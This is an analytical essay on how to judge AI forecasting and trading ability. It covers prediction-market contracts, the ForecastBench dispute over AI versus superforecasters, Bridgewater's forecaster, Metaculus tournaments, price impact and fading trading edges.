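The share-trading trials were hard to interpret partly because a share price never shows whether a forecast was right. A prediction market contract pays out only if a stated event happens, so an evaluator can score the AI's forecast and the market price against the same outcome. But many prediction market prices are much easier to beat than a large company's share price, so a profit there may be weaker evidence of exceptional judgment.

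### What contracts make easier to measure

If a prediction market contract that pays $1 costs 40 cents and the AI puts the chance of the event at 55%, the evaluator knows that the AI disagrees with the market by 15 percentage points. When an AI buys a share, the evaluator learns only that the AI thinks the price is too low.

Rewards for risk also matter less in prediction markets. Shares tend to rise over the years, but a contract on a Senate race does not, because every buyer of "yes" trades against someone who holds "no", and the two sides together always receive $1. A trader who buys at random should lose roughly the fees, so zero profit is a reasonable benchmark and the joint hypothesis problem mostly disappears.

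Some contracts still include a reward for risk. A company that fears a recession might pay 25 cents for a contract with a 20% chance of paying $1 in a recession, because it would receive the money when it needs it most. The seller earns an insurance premium. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) describes a hedge fund that used a Kalshi contract on California's carbon allowance auction in this way. Delayed payment can also distort prices. If interest rates are 4% and the exchange pays no interest, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth only about 96 cents today.

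Prediction market contracts cover elections, court rulings, scientific results and AI itself. An AI that does well on all of these has shown broader judgment than one that only trades shares. Bets on unrelated questions are also independent of each other, although bets on a hundred congressional races on the same night are far from independent.

### Who is on the other side of the trade

Professional traders have moved into these markets quickly. According to Chernikova, institutions traded $26.3 billion of contracts on Kalshi in October 2026, up from $622.7 million in April. The number of institutional accounts that had traded rose from 312 to 822, and 242 of them traded more than $1 million a month. These figures exclude market makers.

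Most trading on Kalshi is on questions that have little to do with the judgment an evaluator wants to test. Sports contracts and combos (contracts that pay only if several events all happen) made up about 85% of the exchange's volume in the 30 days before 20 November. Contracts on finance and economics made up less than 1%. One broker's trades on Kalshi were typically between $100,000 and $250,000, which is a routine size for trades in a giant company's shares. Many contracts on policy or science can therefore be thinly traded even when the exchange as a whole is very busy.

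The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that one group of institutions trades against the biases of small traders, such as their habit of overpaying for longshots. Suppose contracts that cost 5 cents pay out $1 only 3% of the time. A trader who sells them gains an average of 2 cents on each without knowing anything about the events. An AI could learn this rule from past prices and earn a steady profit. An evaluator should therefore compare the AI's profit with that of a few simple rules, such as always selling longshots, applied to the same contracts.

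The top 1% of Polymarket accounts made 91% of the profits from bets on the November 2026 elections, or about $23 million, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. More than half of the accounts lost money. This doesn't show how much skill the winners had, since a few people making large, lucky bets would produce a similar pattern.

Inside information and badly worded rules can let a trader profit without good judgment, as the earlier examples showed, and they can also make a good forecaster lose money. Suppose the public evidence supports a 30% chance that a minister will resign, and a member of the minister's staff who knows it will happen is paying 60 cents a contract. An AI that judges the evidence perfectly will sell to that person and lose 40 cents on every contract. Disputed wording has a similar effect. *The AI Forecasting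 Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) lists the gaming of resolution criteria as a standing weakness of prediction markets that AI forecasters avoid.

### The argument over ForecastBench

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by scoring the AI's probabilities against the price, without trading. ForecastBench, the largest public source of such scores, asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet. Each round has 250 "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, and 250 "market" questions from four forecasting platforms. Only one of the four, Polymarket, is a real-money exchange. Manifold uses play money, while Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative collect forecasts without trading, so many of the "market prices" on ForecastBench are a crowd's average forecasts.

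The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still outperformed the best AI models by a modest margin. In April 2026, the superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions, with 80.3 points to the nearest AI's 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

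Three months later the Forecasting Research Institute, which created the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The Institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system, which searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the Institute had not seen before.

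The comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so the data don't reveal a difference, but this doesn't show that the two are equally good. The Institute noted that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and that the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation because it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

Later that month, Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally work in teams, which do better than individuals. Good Judgment also complained that the AI systems might be copying the market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market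 price with each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

A high correlation with the price isn't a fault in itself, because a sensible forecaster will usually stay close to an accurate price. To judge the forecaster, we need to know whether its departures from the price make its forecasts better or worse.

Good Judgment also cited a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. The newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when its superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but if the market's estimate was correct, anyone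 who rounded it up to 100% would also have been right more than nine times out of ten. There had been only about 14 rate decisions since November 2024, too few to show a small advantage over the market.

### How the copier line works

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (August 2026) proposes a way to measure those departures, starting from ForecastBench's scoring rule for market questions. For each question, the benchmark takes the forecast's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due, then averages these differences. A forecaster who submitted that day's price every time would score zero, and a negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the price.

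The published index turns this adjusted score into points:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C is the average squared error of the market price across all questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. An adjusted score of zero therefore corresponds to 72.3 points.

The price that forecasters see with the question is ten days older than the price on the due date and slightly less accurate, with an average squared error about 0.0076 higher. Someone who copied the older price would score 70.9 points, which Dominus calls the copier line.

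| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Price that forecasters were shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |

Without the market price, ForecastBench's own models scored barely above the 50 points a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. With the price, they improved by about 16 points but still did worse than if they had copied it. Much of a high score can therefore come from the price in the question rather than from forecasting ability.

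Dominus then tested each forecaster with at least 50 resolved market questions by repeatedly redrawing its questions at random. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 of the 527 forecasters were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate. Before that correction, Cassi had a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters had one of 0.017.

Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but the test uses scores measured against the newer price. Someone who copied the older price would, on average, score worse than the newer one, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price they were shown. On the smaller published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries were at or below the copier line. That comparison uses the right price but doesn't test for luck. The 527 also appear to include many older models, and probably runs in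 which ForecastBench withheld the price, so we can learn little from the count about the best systems of late 2026.

Even a very good forecaster would find this test hard to pass. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and a forecaster can't improve much on a price of 97% if it is roughly right.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters don't need the correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the Institute recruited in 2024 as the human standard. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because it had just topped the leaderboard, presumably on many of the same questions. A fairer test of Cassi would use only questions asked after July 2026.

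The superforecasters' result has a different weakness, which is that it comes from 57 questions that 39 people answered on a single day. Their average squared error was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market, and a handful of surprising events could account for that gap. The AI systems answered up to 3,076 later questions, so the two groups have never answered the same ones. The superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the market's errors on newer questions raised C.

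In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment calls for a contest in which humans and AI answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information. The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which could provide one, but it doesn't appear to have published results as of early December.

### Bridgewater's test on busier markets

A forecaster with a worse Brier score than the price can still make money, as the algebra on profit and accuracy showed. The clearest published example is an AI system from the hedge fund Bridgewater, described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Several AI agents research a question separately, and a supervising agent looks up the facts on which they disagree. A final step moves the forecast further from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

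On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system had a Brier score of 0.075, compared with 0.097 for the market price, which it could see. Alur and colleagues then built a harder test from 322 contracts on politics, economics and technology that settled on a popular prediction market in April and May 2025. They asked about each contract on five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. On this test, the system was less accurate than the market price, with a Brier score of 0.126 compared with 0.111.

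The AI's forecast still contained information that the price didn't reflect. The best mixture, with a weight of 0.33 on the AI's forecast and 0.67 on the price, had a Brier score of 0.106, better than either alone.

Alur and colleagues didn't calculate trading profits, but their figures are enough to estimate a minimum. Let d be the gap between the AI's forecast and the price, A the average profit per question from buying d contracts, and B the average of d². The difference in Brier scores gives 2A − B = −0.0152, and the best weight for the AI's forecast is A / B = 0.33, so A is about 0.015 and B is about 0.045. The average number of contracts per question can't exceed √B, or 0.21, so the profit is at least 0.015 / 0.21, or about 7 cents per contract. The AI could therefore have made a good profit before costs, even though it was clearly less accurate than the market.

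That estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, and at the low end the same calculation guarantees less than 2 cents, which fees and the gap between buying and selling prices could easily exceed. The interval may be too narrow if its calculation assumes that five questions about the same contract are independent.

The test was also a backtest, so later news could have leaked into the AI's searches. Alur and colleagues estimate that this happened in about 1.65% of search results. On ForecastBench questions, removing every suspicious result hardly changed the AI's score. But the mixture's lead over the price was only 0.005. Leaks on about 27 of the 1,610 questions would account for the whole lead if, on each one, the price was 30%, the event happened, and the AI found out and said 100%.

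A live trial in August 2025 ruled out leaks. On 64 contracts that settled within days, the AI scored 0.100 without seeing prices, and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better). The sample was too small to show which forecast more accurately, but the result is promising. When Alur and colleagues cut off the AI's access to news, it scored 0.361, much worse than always forecasting 50%.

Even these markets were not liquid enough for a large trader. A contract qualified once people had traded 5,000 units of it. If each unit paid $1, as little as $5,000 depended on the outcome, and a trader with a real edge might have earned a few hundred dollars before moving the price.

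By contrast, Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) found that across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the leading models added almost nothing to a liquid price, and that newer models added no more than older ones. It also found that superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models, but this estimate relies on the same single round from 2024. Vaticinus is a forecasting company, so it too has an interest in the question. The two findings are compatible if most of the benefit of Bridgewater's system comes from its careful research and repeated forecasts rather than from the underlying model.

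### Contests against people

Forecasting tournaments usually compare AI systems with people instead of with a price. The best known is the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots forecast the answers to about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning the summer contest at 15%.

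On 20 August a bot was leading the contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The contest ended in September with AI systems in the top two places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that this was the first time an AI had won.

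Luck can have a large effect on rankings based on fifty questions. Preseen's bot ranked third in the spring but was 40th at one point in the summer. Only two of the ten best humans from the spring were still in the top ten then.

Metaculus also compares teams of bots with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, which is effectively a tie (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026, so the bots have improved a lot. The top four individual forecasters were still all human. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, which suggests that most bots are much weaker than the best ones.

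These contests compare an AI with the best human forecasters, which a trading record doesn't do. But a tournament win doesn't show that the winner knows more than a liquid market. If a contest includes questions that Polymarket also covers, an entrant who copies its prices could beat many thoughtful people without adding any insight. To show that an AI outperforms both the experts and the market, an evaluator needs to score the AI's forecasts, the experts' forecasts and the market price on the same questions.

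### Thirty-five dollars to two million

The most dramatic evidence of AI profits on prediction markets is the Kalshi account that grew from $35 to $2 million. Astral Codex Ten identifies the company behind it as Preseen. The source is a conversation with Preseen's founder at a conference, and the story includes no trading records. Without them, nobody outside the company can check whether the founder added money along the way, ran other accounts that failed, or made the largest profits from trades that needed no forecasting. If the founder had added $100,000 halfway through, for example, the gain would still be large but far less than 57,000-fold.

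Preseen's bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup and first in a Metaculus contest on finance. These public results make it more plausible that the company's AI forecasts well, but they don't confirm the profit.

The other start-up claim in the same article shows why records matter. A founder said that their AI was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio that didn't depend on the market's direction, and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Astral Codex Ten attributes the stock market claim to FutureSearch, whose published results were much weaker by August. The founder may have been describing different portfolios, but a reader can't tell from the article.

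If Preseen's report is accurate, the money doubled about every two weeks, growing roughly 5% a day. At its average return before fees, Renaissance's Medallion fund would have needed 22 years to multiply its money as much. But Medallion trades against other professionals in some of the world's most liquid markets, while an account that starts with $35 can put all its money into small pricing errors that no large fund would bother to correct. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Preseen's AI judges the future far better than Renaissance does. Growth of 5% a day is possible only where prices are often badly wrong, so the reported growth is stronger evidence that Kalshi's prices were poor than that the AI's judgment was exceptional.

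A company could document such a profit fairly easily on Polymarket's public ledger. It would need to name all its accounts before trading, so that it couldn't later reveal only the successful ones. It could also publish an encrypted copy of each forecast before the event and release the key afterwards. An evaluator could then check whether the AI was still profitable on the contracts with the most professional trading, where careless bettors have less influence on the price.

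## What happens to an edge once an AI trades on it?

The Kalshi start-up's easy gains ran out after its AI had taken most of them and competitors had begun taking the rest. An edge in a larger market can shrink for similar reasons, so an AI's profits may fall even if it forecasts as well as ever.

### The cost of moving the price

A trader who buys a share pushes up its price, and a large order pushes it further than a small one. Researchers estimate this price impact with the square-root law:

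price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

If a share typically moves 2% a day and an AI buys 1% of a day's volume, the price rises by about 0.2%, which is 2% times the square root of 0.01. An order four times as large moves the price twice as much.

*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) tested the law on every account that traded liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. The study treated a run of purchases or sales by one trader as a single large order. Across 2,299 sets of share data, impact grew in proportion to order size raised to the power of 0.489 on average, or 0.500 after correction for a small bias in the method. The law also includes a multiplier, which averaged 0.84 and would reduce the 20 basis points to 17.

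The exact formula is still disputed. *Beyond the square root* (2014) examines several million large orders in American shares and argues for a logarithm instead. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) notes that theorists don't agree on why the square-root law holds. But *Co-impact* (2018) finds that the law works fairly well for orders between 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume, which includes the examples below.

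A price impact of 20 basis points would wipe out most of the daily edges reported for language models. Chen and Pu's alpha was 18.4 or 33 basis points a day, depending on which of their figures is right. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) reports an average return of 34 basis points a day before costs, from buying shares with good headlines and betting against those with bad ones. Chen and Pu's estimate of trading costs includes the gap between buying and selling prices but leaves out price impact, which is reasonable only for a small account.

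The square-root law also gives an estimate of a strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can trade before price impact consumes its edge. Let Q be the money invested in each share, V the value of that share's daily trading, α the daily alpha, σ the daily volatility and u the fraction of the portfolio replaced each day. If buying and later selling a position costs about one full price impact in total, the daily profit per share is:

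profit = Q × (α − uσ√(Q/V))

Profit falls to zero at the capacity, Q = V(α/(uσ))². It is highest at four ninths of capacity, where impact equals two thirds of the alpha. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) derives the same fraction for square-root impact.

Suppose Chen and Pu's figure of 18.4 basis points is accurate, with 57% of the portfolio replaced each day. Suppose also that the portfolio is split equally among 20 shares, each with 2% volatility and $1 billion in daily trading.

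| Portfolio | Daily alpha after impact | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 14.8 basis points | $30,000 |
| $100 million | 10.3 basis points | $103,000 |
| $232 million | 6.1 basis points | $142,000 |
| $400 million | 2.3 basis points | $91,000 |
| $600 million | −1.3 basis points | −$81,000 |

The capacity is about $520 million. It would be much lower if the AI made all its trades in the opening auction, as in Chen and Pu's simulation, because only a small part of the day's trading happens there.

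If the portfolio grew from $20 million to $232 million, its daily alpha would fall by more than half. An evaluator who saw only the percentages might think the AI was getting worse, even though it was forecasting just as well and making almost five times as much money. As *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) argues, limited capacity doesn't mean the underlying signal is false.

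Impact also makes skill harder to prove. At the most profitable size, the AI keeps a third of its original alpha. If its volatility stays the same, its information ratio also falls to a third, and the record must be nine times as long to give the same statistical power. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the account small. A paper portfolio also works, unless the AI is trading the same shares with real money, because the paper portfolio would then count price rises caused by the AI's own purchases as profit.

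### Money follows a good record

Investors can also remove a fund's extra return by giving it too much money. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) assumes that managers differ in skill, that each extra dollar is harder to invest well, and that investors learn about skill from past returns. Under these assumptions, investors add money to a successful fund until they expect it to return no more than a passive benchmark.

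Suppose one manager can beat the benchmark by 5% a year on a small amount of money and another by 3%. Both charge a fee of 1%, and each additional $1 billion lowers a fund's return by one percentage point. The first fund grows to $4 billion, where its return after costs and fees is 5% − 4% − 1%, or zero, above the benchmark. The second stops growing at $2 billion. Investors in both funds now earn the same return, but the more skilled manager has a larger fund and so collects $40 million a year in fees, compared with $20 million for the other.

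Berk and Green conclude that a lack of lasting outperformance doesn't imply a lack of skill. This fits Fama and French's finding that fees absorbed most of what skilled managers earned. But Berk and Green's argument depends on returns falling as funds grow, and the evidence for that is mixed. *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* compares funds just above and just below the cut-offs for Morningstar's ratings, since a slightly better rating attracts more money. It finds little evidence that the extra money lowered returns. Even if that is true of mutual funds that trade slowly, it may not be true of an AI that replaces half its portfolio every day. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green's model contains errors and offers an alternative.

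Hedge funds that use AI to make predictions lost their early advantage, but having too much money in these funds doesn't seem to be the reason. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, find that these funds once outperformed others but that their lead later declined. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), the lead was about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017 and indistinguishable from zero afterwards, even for early adopters. The funds' share of all hedge fund assets stayed below about 0.6% until 2020 and rose sharply only from 2021, after the lead had gone.

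### How an edge fades

Imitation is a more likely explanation. In 2016 the finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff published a study of 97 patterns that academics had found in share returns. The patterns' returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A 10% annual return in the original study would therefore have fallen to 7.4% and then to 4.2%.

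McLean and Pontiff treat the first drop as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since a pattern that was partly luck should weaken as soon as new data arrive. They attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who read the research and traded on it. An AI's profits could fall for either reason. Chen and Pu published their portfolio rule in January 2026, so if its returns have dropped since then, an evaluator would have to work out whether the early returns came from luck or other traders had copied the rule.

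Keeping a method secret doesn't fully protect it, because other traders can learn from the AI's orders. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that, for a given total amount of trading, a trader reveals the least information by trading at a steady rate. Imitators also reduce how much the AI can trade profitably, because their orders move the price too. If ten AIs each buy 1% of a day's volume on the same signal, each faces the price impact of a 10% order, which in the earlier example is 63 basis points instead of 20.

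A fading edge may never produce a convincing record. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, Meng and Chen (2026) estimate that a trading signal took about 58 months to lose half its value before AI became common, and would take 18 months if 70% of institutions used AI. These estimates come from a model tested on simulated data, so they are useful mainly as an illustration. If an AI starts with an information ratio of 1 that halves every 18 months, its expected t-statistic peaks at 0.94 after 2.7 years, then falls because later returns add more noise than profit. The AI would need a starting ratio of about 2.6 to have an 80% chance of passing a 5% significance test at that peak.

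An edge can also disappear for reasons other than imitation. In *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026), Kurth, Eisler and colleagues studied a simple rule of buying what has recently risen and selling what has recently fallen, across about 100 futures contracts (agreements to trade at a later date). The Sharpe ratio of the fastest version of the rule fell from 0.84 in 1995 to 2009 to 0.12 in 2009 to 2025.

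Kurth and colleagues reject the idea that too much money in such strategies caused the decline. Assets in them peaked in 2022, long after the profits had gone, and price impact would have lowered the ratio by only about 0.1. They argue instead that trends were partly self-fulfilling, because followers pushed prices further in the same direction. That stopped working on some contracts when fast electronic market makers began to withdraw their offers ahead of predictable orders. If so, part of the old profit never depended on anyone's judgment of what an asset was worth. But the evidence for the decline is weaker than it looks from the two ratios, which differ by only about two standard errors, and the researchers chose the dividing date after seeing the returns.

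The economist Andrew Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis, proposed in 2004, puts these cases into a wider theory that compares traders to species competing for food. A profitable strategy attracts imitators until it is no longer profitable. Some traders then leave or go bankrupt, and the opportunity may return. Markets don't necessarily become more efficient over time. By one of Lo's measures, American share prices were harder to predict in the 1950s than in the early 1990s. An AI's profit therefore depends on which other traders are active as well as on its own ability.

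### When AIs set the prices

Suppose the human crowd would price a contract at 50 cents and a superhuman AI correctly estimates a 54% chance that it will pay $1. The first such AI trades mostly against people and profits from the difference. Once many traders use the same AI, they push the price to 54 cents, and none of them has a profitable bet left, although each still judges the event better than the crowd did. In the same way, two chess engines that always draw with each other might both beat any human.

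Meng and Chen reach this result in their model, where the extra return from investing in AI is zero once every institution uses similar systems. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, simulates the intermediate steps with neural networks that trade in artificial markets. The value of upgrading to a stronger network fell 44% as more rivals did the same, because prices already reflected much of the information a stronger network could extract. Real data show a similar but slight overlap between prices and analysis. Adding current market information to forecasts of company earnings reduced the errors of a simple statistical model by 0.60% and those of a richer model by 0.14%.

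The argument weakens the case against an unprofitable AI, but it isn't evidence that the AI is good. A superhuman AI among equals earns nothing before costs, and so does one that buys at random at fair prices. Adding human traders to the market wouldn't show which AI is which, because the humans would also trade at fair prices and lose little more than their trading costs. Only forecasts that the AIs made before seeing the price could tell them apart.

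Competition from superhuman rivals would not explain large losses either. If such rivals had made the prices in Alpha Arena fair, the models there would have lost only their fees on average. Any larger loss would have to come from bad luck or from how they borrowed and sized their bets.

### Has AI trading changed prices?

ChatGPT's occasional outages let researchers compare markets with and without it. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) concludes that many investors use ChatGPT in ways that affect their trades, and that this makes share prices more informative in the long run. Trading volume fell during outages, particularly for companies with fresh news, according to the fuller abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Orders also moved prices less, as we would expect if fewer well-informed people were trading.

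A second study of outages, *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, finds that prices absorbed information more slowly when ChatGPT was down, and that the improvement in efficiency peaked about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch and then declined. Its explanation is that AI helps investors understand information but also leads them to make the same mistakes. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) also presents evidence that ChatGPT makes small investors' trades more alike, and that prices overreact and later reverse.

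These studies show that people who consult a chatbot can affect prices, but not that AIs already set them. The funds in Chen, Sialm and Xu's study, where AI drives the predictions, managed only about $12 billion in 2024.

Lopez-Lira and Tang tested the same model, GPT-4, on headlines from several years, which gives more direct evidence of what happens to an AI's profits. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. They suggest that prices became more efficient as people adopted language models. Adoption can't explain the first drop, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. The later decline fits their explanation better, but the difference between 2022 and 2024 is only about 1.3 standard errors.

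### New events and new errors

One reply to the argument about superhuman rivals is that there is always new information to price. Every merger, court ruling and product launch raises new questions about what assets are worth, and someone has to answer them first. Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning also implies that some profit must remain to pay for the analysis.

Markets still leave room for profit after news, though perhaps not for long. *Warp speed price moves* (2026) finds that the prices of the most liquid American shares now adjust extremely fast to earnings announcements made outside normal trading hours. Trades made just after those announcements still earned 0.72% on average, after accounting for the gap between buying and selling prices.

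Much of that profit may come from speed, especially if many of the traders are copies of the same model. New events make judgment profitable only if some traders interpret them better than others or know something the others don't.

It isn't clear how alike AI traders are. Chen, Sialm and Xu find that AI hedge funds' returns move together less than those of other funds in the same category, with an average correlation of 0.021 versus 0.124. But *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), an earlier draft of the same study, reported that AI funds moved together more than others, so the result evidently depends on the methods or data. Most of these funds trade broad markets using statistical methods, so we may learn little from them about how a thousand copies of one chatbot would trade.

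If AI traders share mistakes, such as the overreactions He describes, a better judge could profit from them. But the profit may take time, because a shared mistake can keep moving prices in the wrong direction. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, warns that a false pattern can appear valid for a while if enough models trade on it. An AI that recognised the pattern as false could lose money until the others stopped.

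AI traders might also leave more profit for investors who discover new facts. In one of Shimao's models, prices reflected about 16% less private information once advanced AI had spread and investors had retrained their systems. A better public forecast gives investors less reason to act on private clues, such as a supplier's unexpectedly full order book, so less of that information reaches the price. A larger share of profits could then come from finding facts rather than interpreting public information.

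### Comparing profits from different years

A fading profit is therefore weak evidence against an AI's skill. Before concluding that the AI's judgment has declined, an evaluator should check whether the account grew, whether rivals began making the same trades, and whether the AI's forecasts became less accurate.

A profit that lasts for years is stronger evidence than one large gain, both because it is harder to get by luck and because it suggests the AI kept finding new edges. If a typical edge halves every 18 months, an edge found in year one retains about 10% of its value after five years. An AI that still earns as much by then, trading a similar amount of money, must have found most of its current edge since it started.

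This reasoning works only if others could have copied the original edge. An AI that has exclusive data, or trades too little money to attract competitors, could profit from one discovery for a long time. If a strategy still makes money after everyone knows how it works, the profit may be a reward for risk, which doesn't have to disappear when people learn about it.

Profits from different years also measure skill against different opponents. GPT-4's ratio fell from 3.68 in 2022 to 1.22 in 2024, although the model was the same. A newer model with a ratio of 2 in 2024 would look worse than GPT-4 did in 2022, even though it did better than GPT-4 in the same market. Accuracy scores have a similar problem, since some years are harder to predict than others.

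The side-by-side paper trading described earlier would give the scores a common reference until the old model's edge is gone. After that, a lead over the old model is just a lead over the market. The evaluator can then compare the models in a chain, with A and B trading together in 2026 and B and C in 2027. But if each comparison of returns has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the standard error for A against C is about 4.2 points. The chain also assumes that B's ability didn't depend on the year.

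## Would success at trading carry over to questions no market prices?

Suppose an AI beats liquid markets for years, and nobody can attribute its profits to luck, risk, speed or inside information. A government then asks it whether a vaccine programme will still be worth its cost in thirty years. No market prices that question, and experts who know less than the AI can't grade its answer. The trading record is a reason to trust the answer only if the same ability works on both kinds of question.

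### The case for transfer

Prices depend on much more than finance. A drug company's share price depends on clinical trials, the oil price on wars, and a chip maker's share price on engineering and export rules. To profit in all of these markets, an AI has to find the relevant facts, discount unreliable sources and judge how people will react. It needs the same skills to give a good answer about the vaccine programme.

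Preseen's bot won a finance tournament on Metaculus and came third in a general one, which is some evidence that forecasting skill in finance carries over to other subjects. But the subject seems to matter. Astral Codex Ten's best guess in July 2026 was that the top bots were very slightly better than the top humans in finance and very slightly worse at everything else. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from data series, before any system had ranked above them on questions from forecasting platforms.

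In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock call geopolitics "algorithm-unfriendly" because its data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases resemble a new one. The first problem is smaller for language models, which can read a diplomatic statement as easily as a balance sheet, but the second affects any forecaster. Human forecasting skill doesn't transfer perfectly either. Astral Codex Ten mentions that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters did.

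An evaluator could measure transfer directly by ranking AI systems on their trading and on their forecasts of non-financial events, then correlating the two rankings. If the true correlation were 0.5, the evaluator would need about 24 systems for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% threshold, and more systems if luck had a large effect on the trading results. The systems should be of similar general ability, because otherwise a high correlation might only mean that newer models are better at everything.

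### Questions that trading gives no practice in

A trader who holds shares for a day gets a result every day and can correct a bad habit within weeks. Nobody gets such quick feedback on thirty-year forecasts. General forecasting contests don't provide feedback on long-range forecasts either, because their questions also settle quickly. All 297 scored questions in the contest described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* settled between January and May 2026, including one about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Good Judgment complains that benchmark questions about football goals or temperature records are unlike the new situations decision-makers face, where there is little data.

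Training an AI to make money by trading could also teach it skills that don't help with other questions. A trader profits by predicting what investors will pay, so an AI could become very good at anticipating investors' reactions to a drug trial without becoming better at judging whether the drug works.

Some questions have no observable answer. If a government rescues a bank, nobody will observe what would have happened without the rescue. Whether a hospital should treat the youngest patients first depends partly on values, and no later event will show that one answer was correct. An AI can still help by predicting how many patients would survive under each rule. Those predictions can be at least partly tested, but a record of accurate predictions doesn't give the AI authority to decide which rule is fair.

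### How predictable are world events?

Even an ideal forecaster may not be able to do much better than the best humans. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this in geopolitics, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools, because they attribute most of the remaining error to chance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that machines dominate chess because of their speed, which matters little for predicting an election. They admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for known human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities, so a small AI lead would not settle the argument.

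Daniel Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study that compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for box-office revenue. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting.

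Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. The prediction markets in the sports data beat always guessing 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, compared with 0.13 for professional forecasters on Metaculus. Reeves and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked only at games between winning and losing teams, where the markets' advantage was still small.

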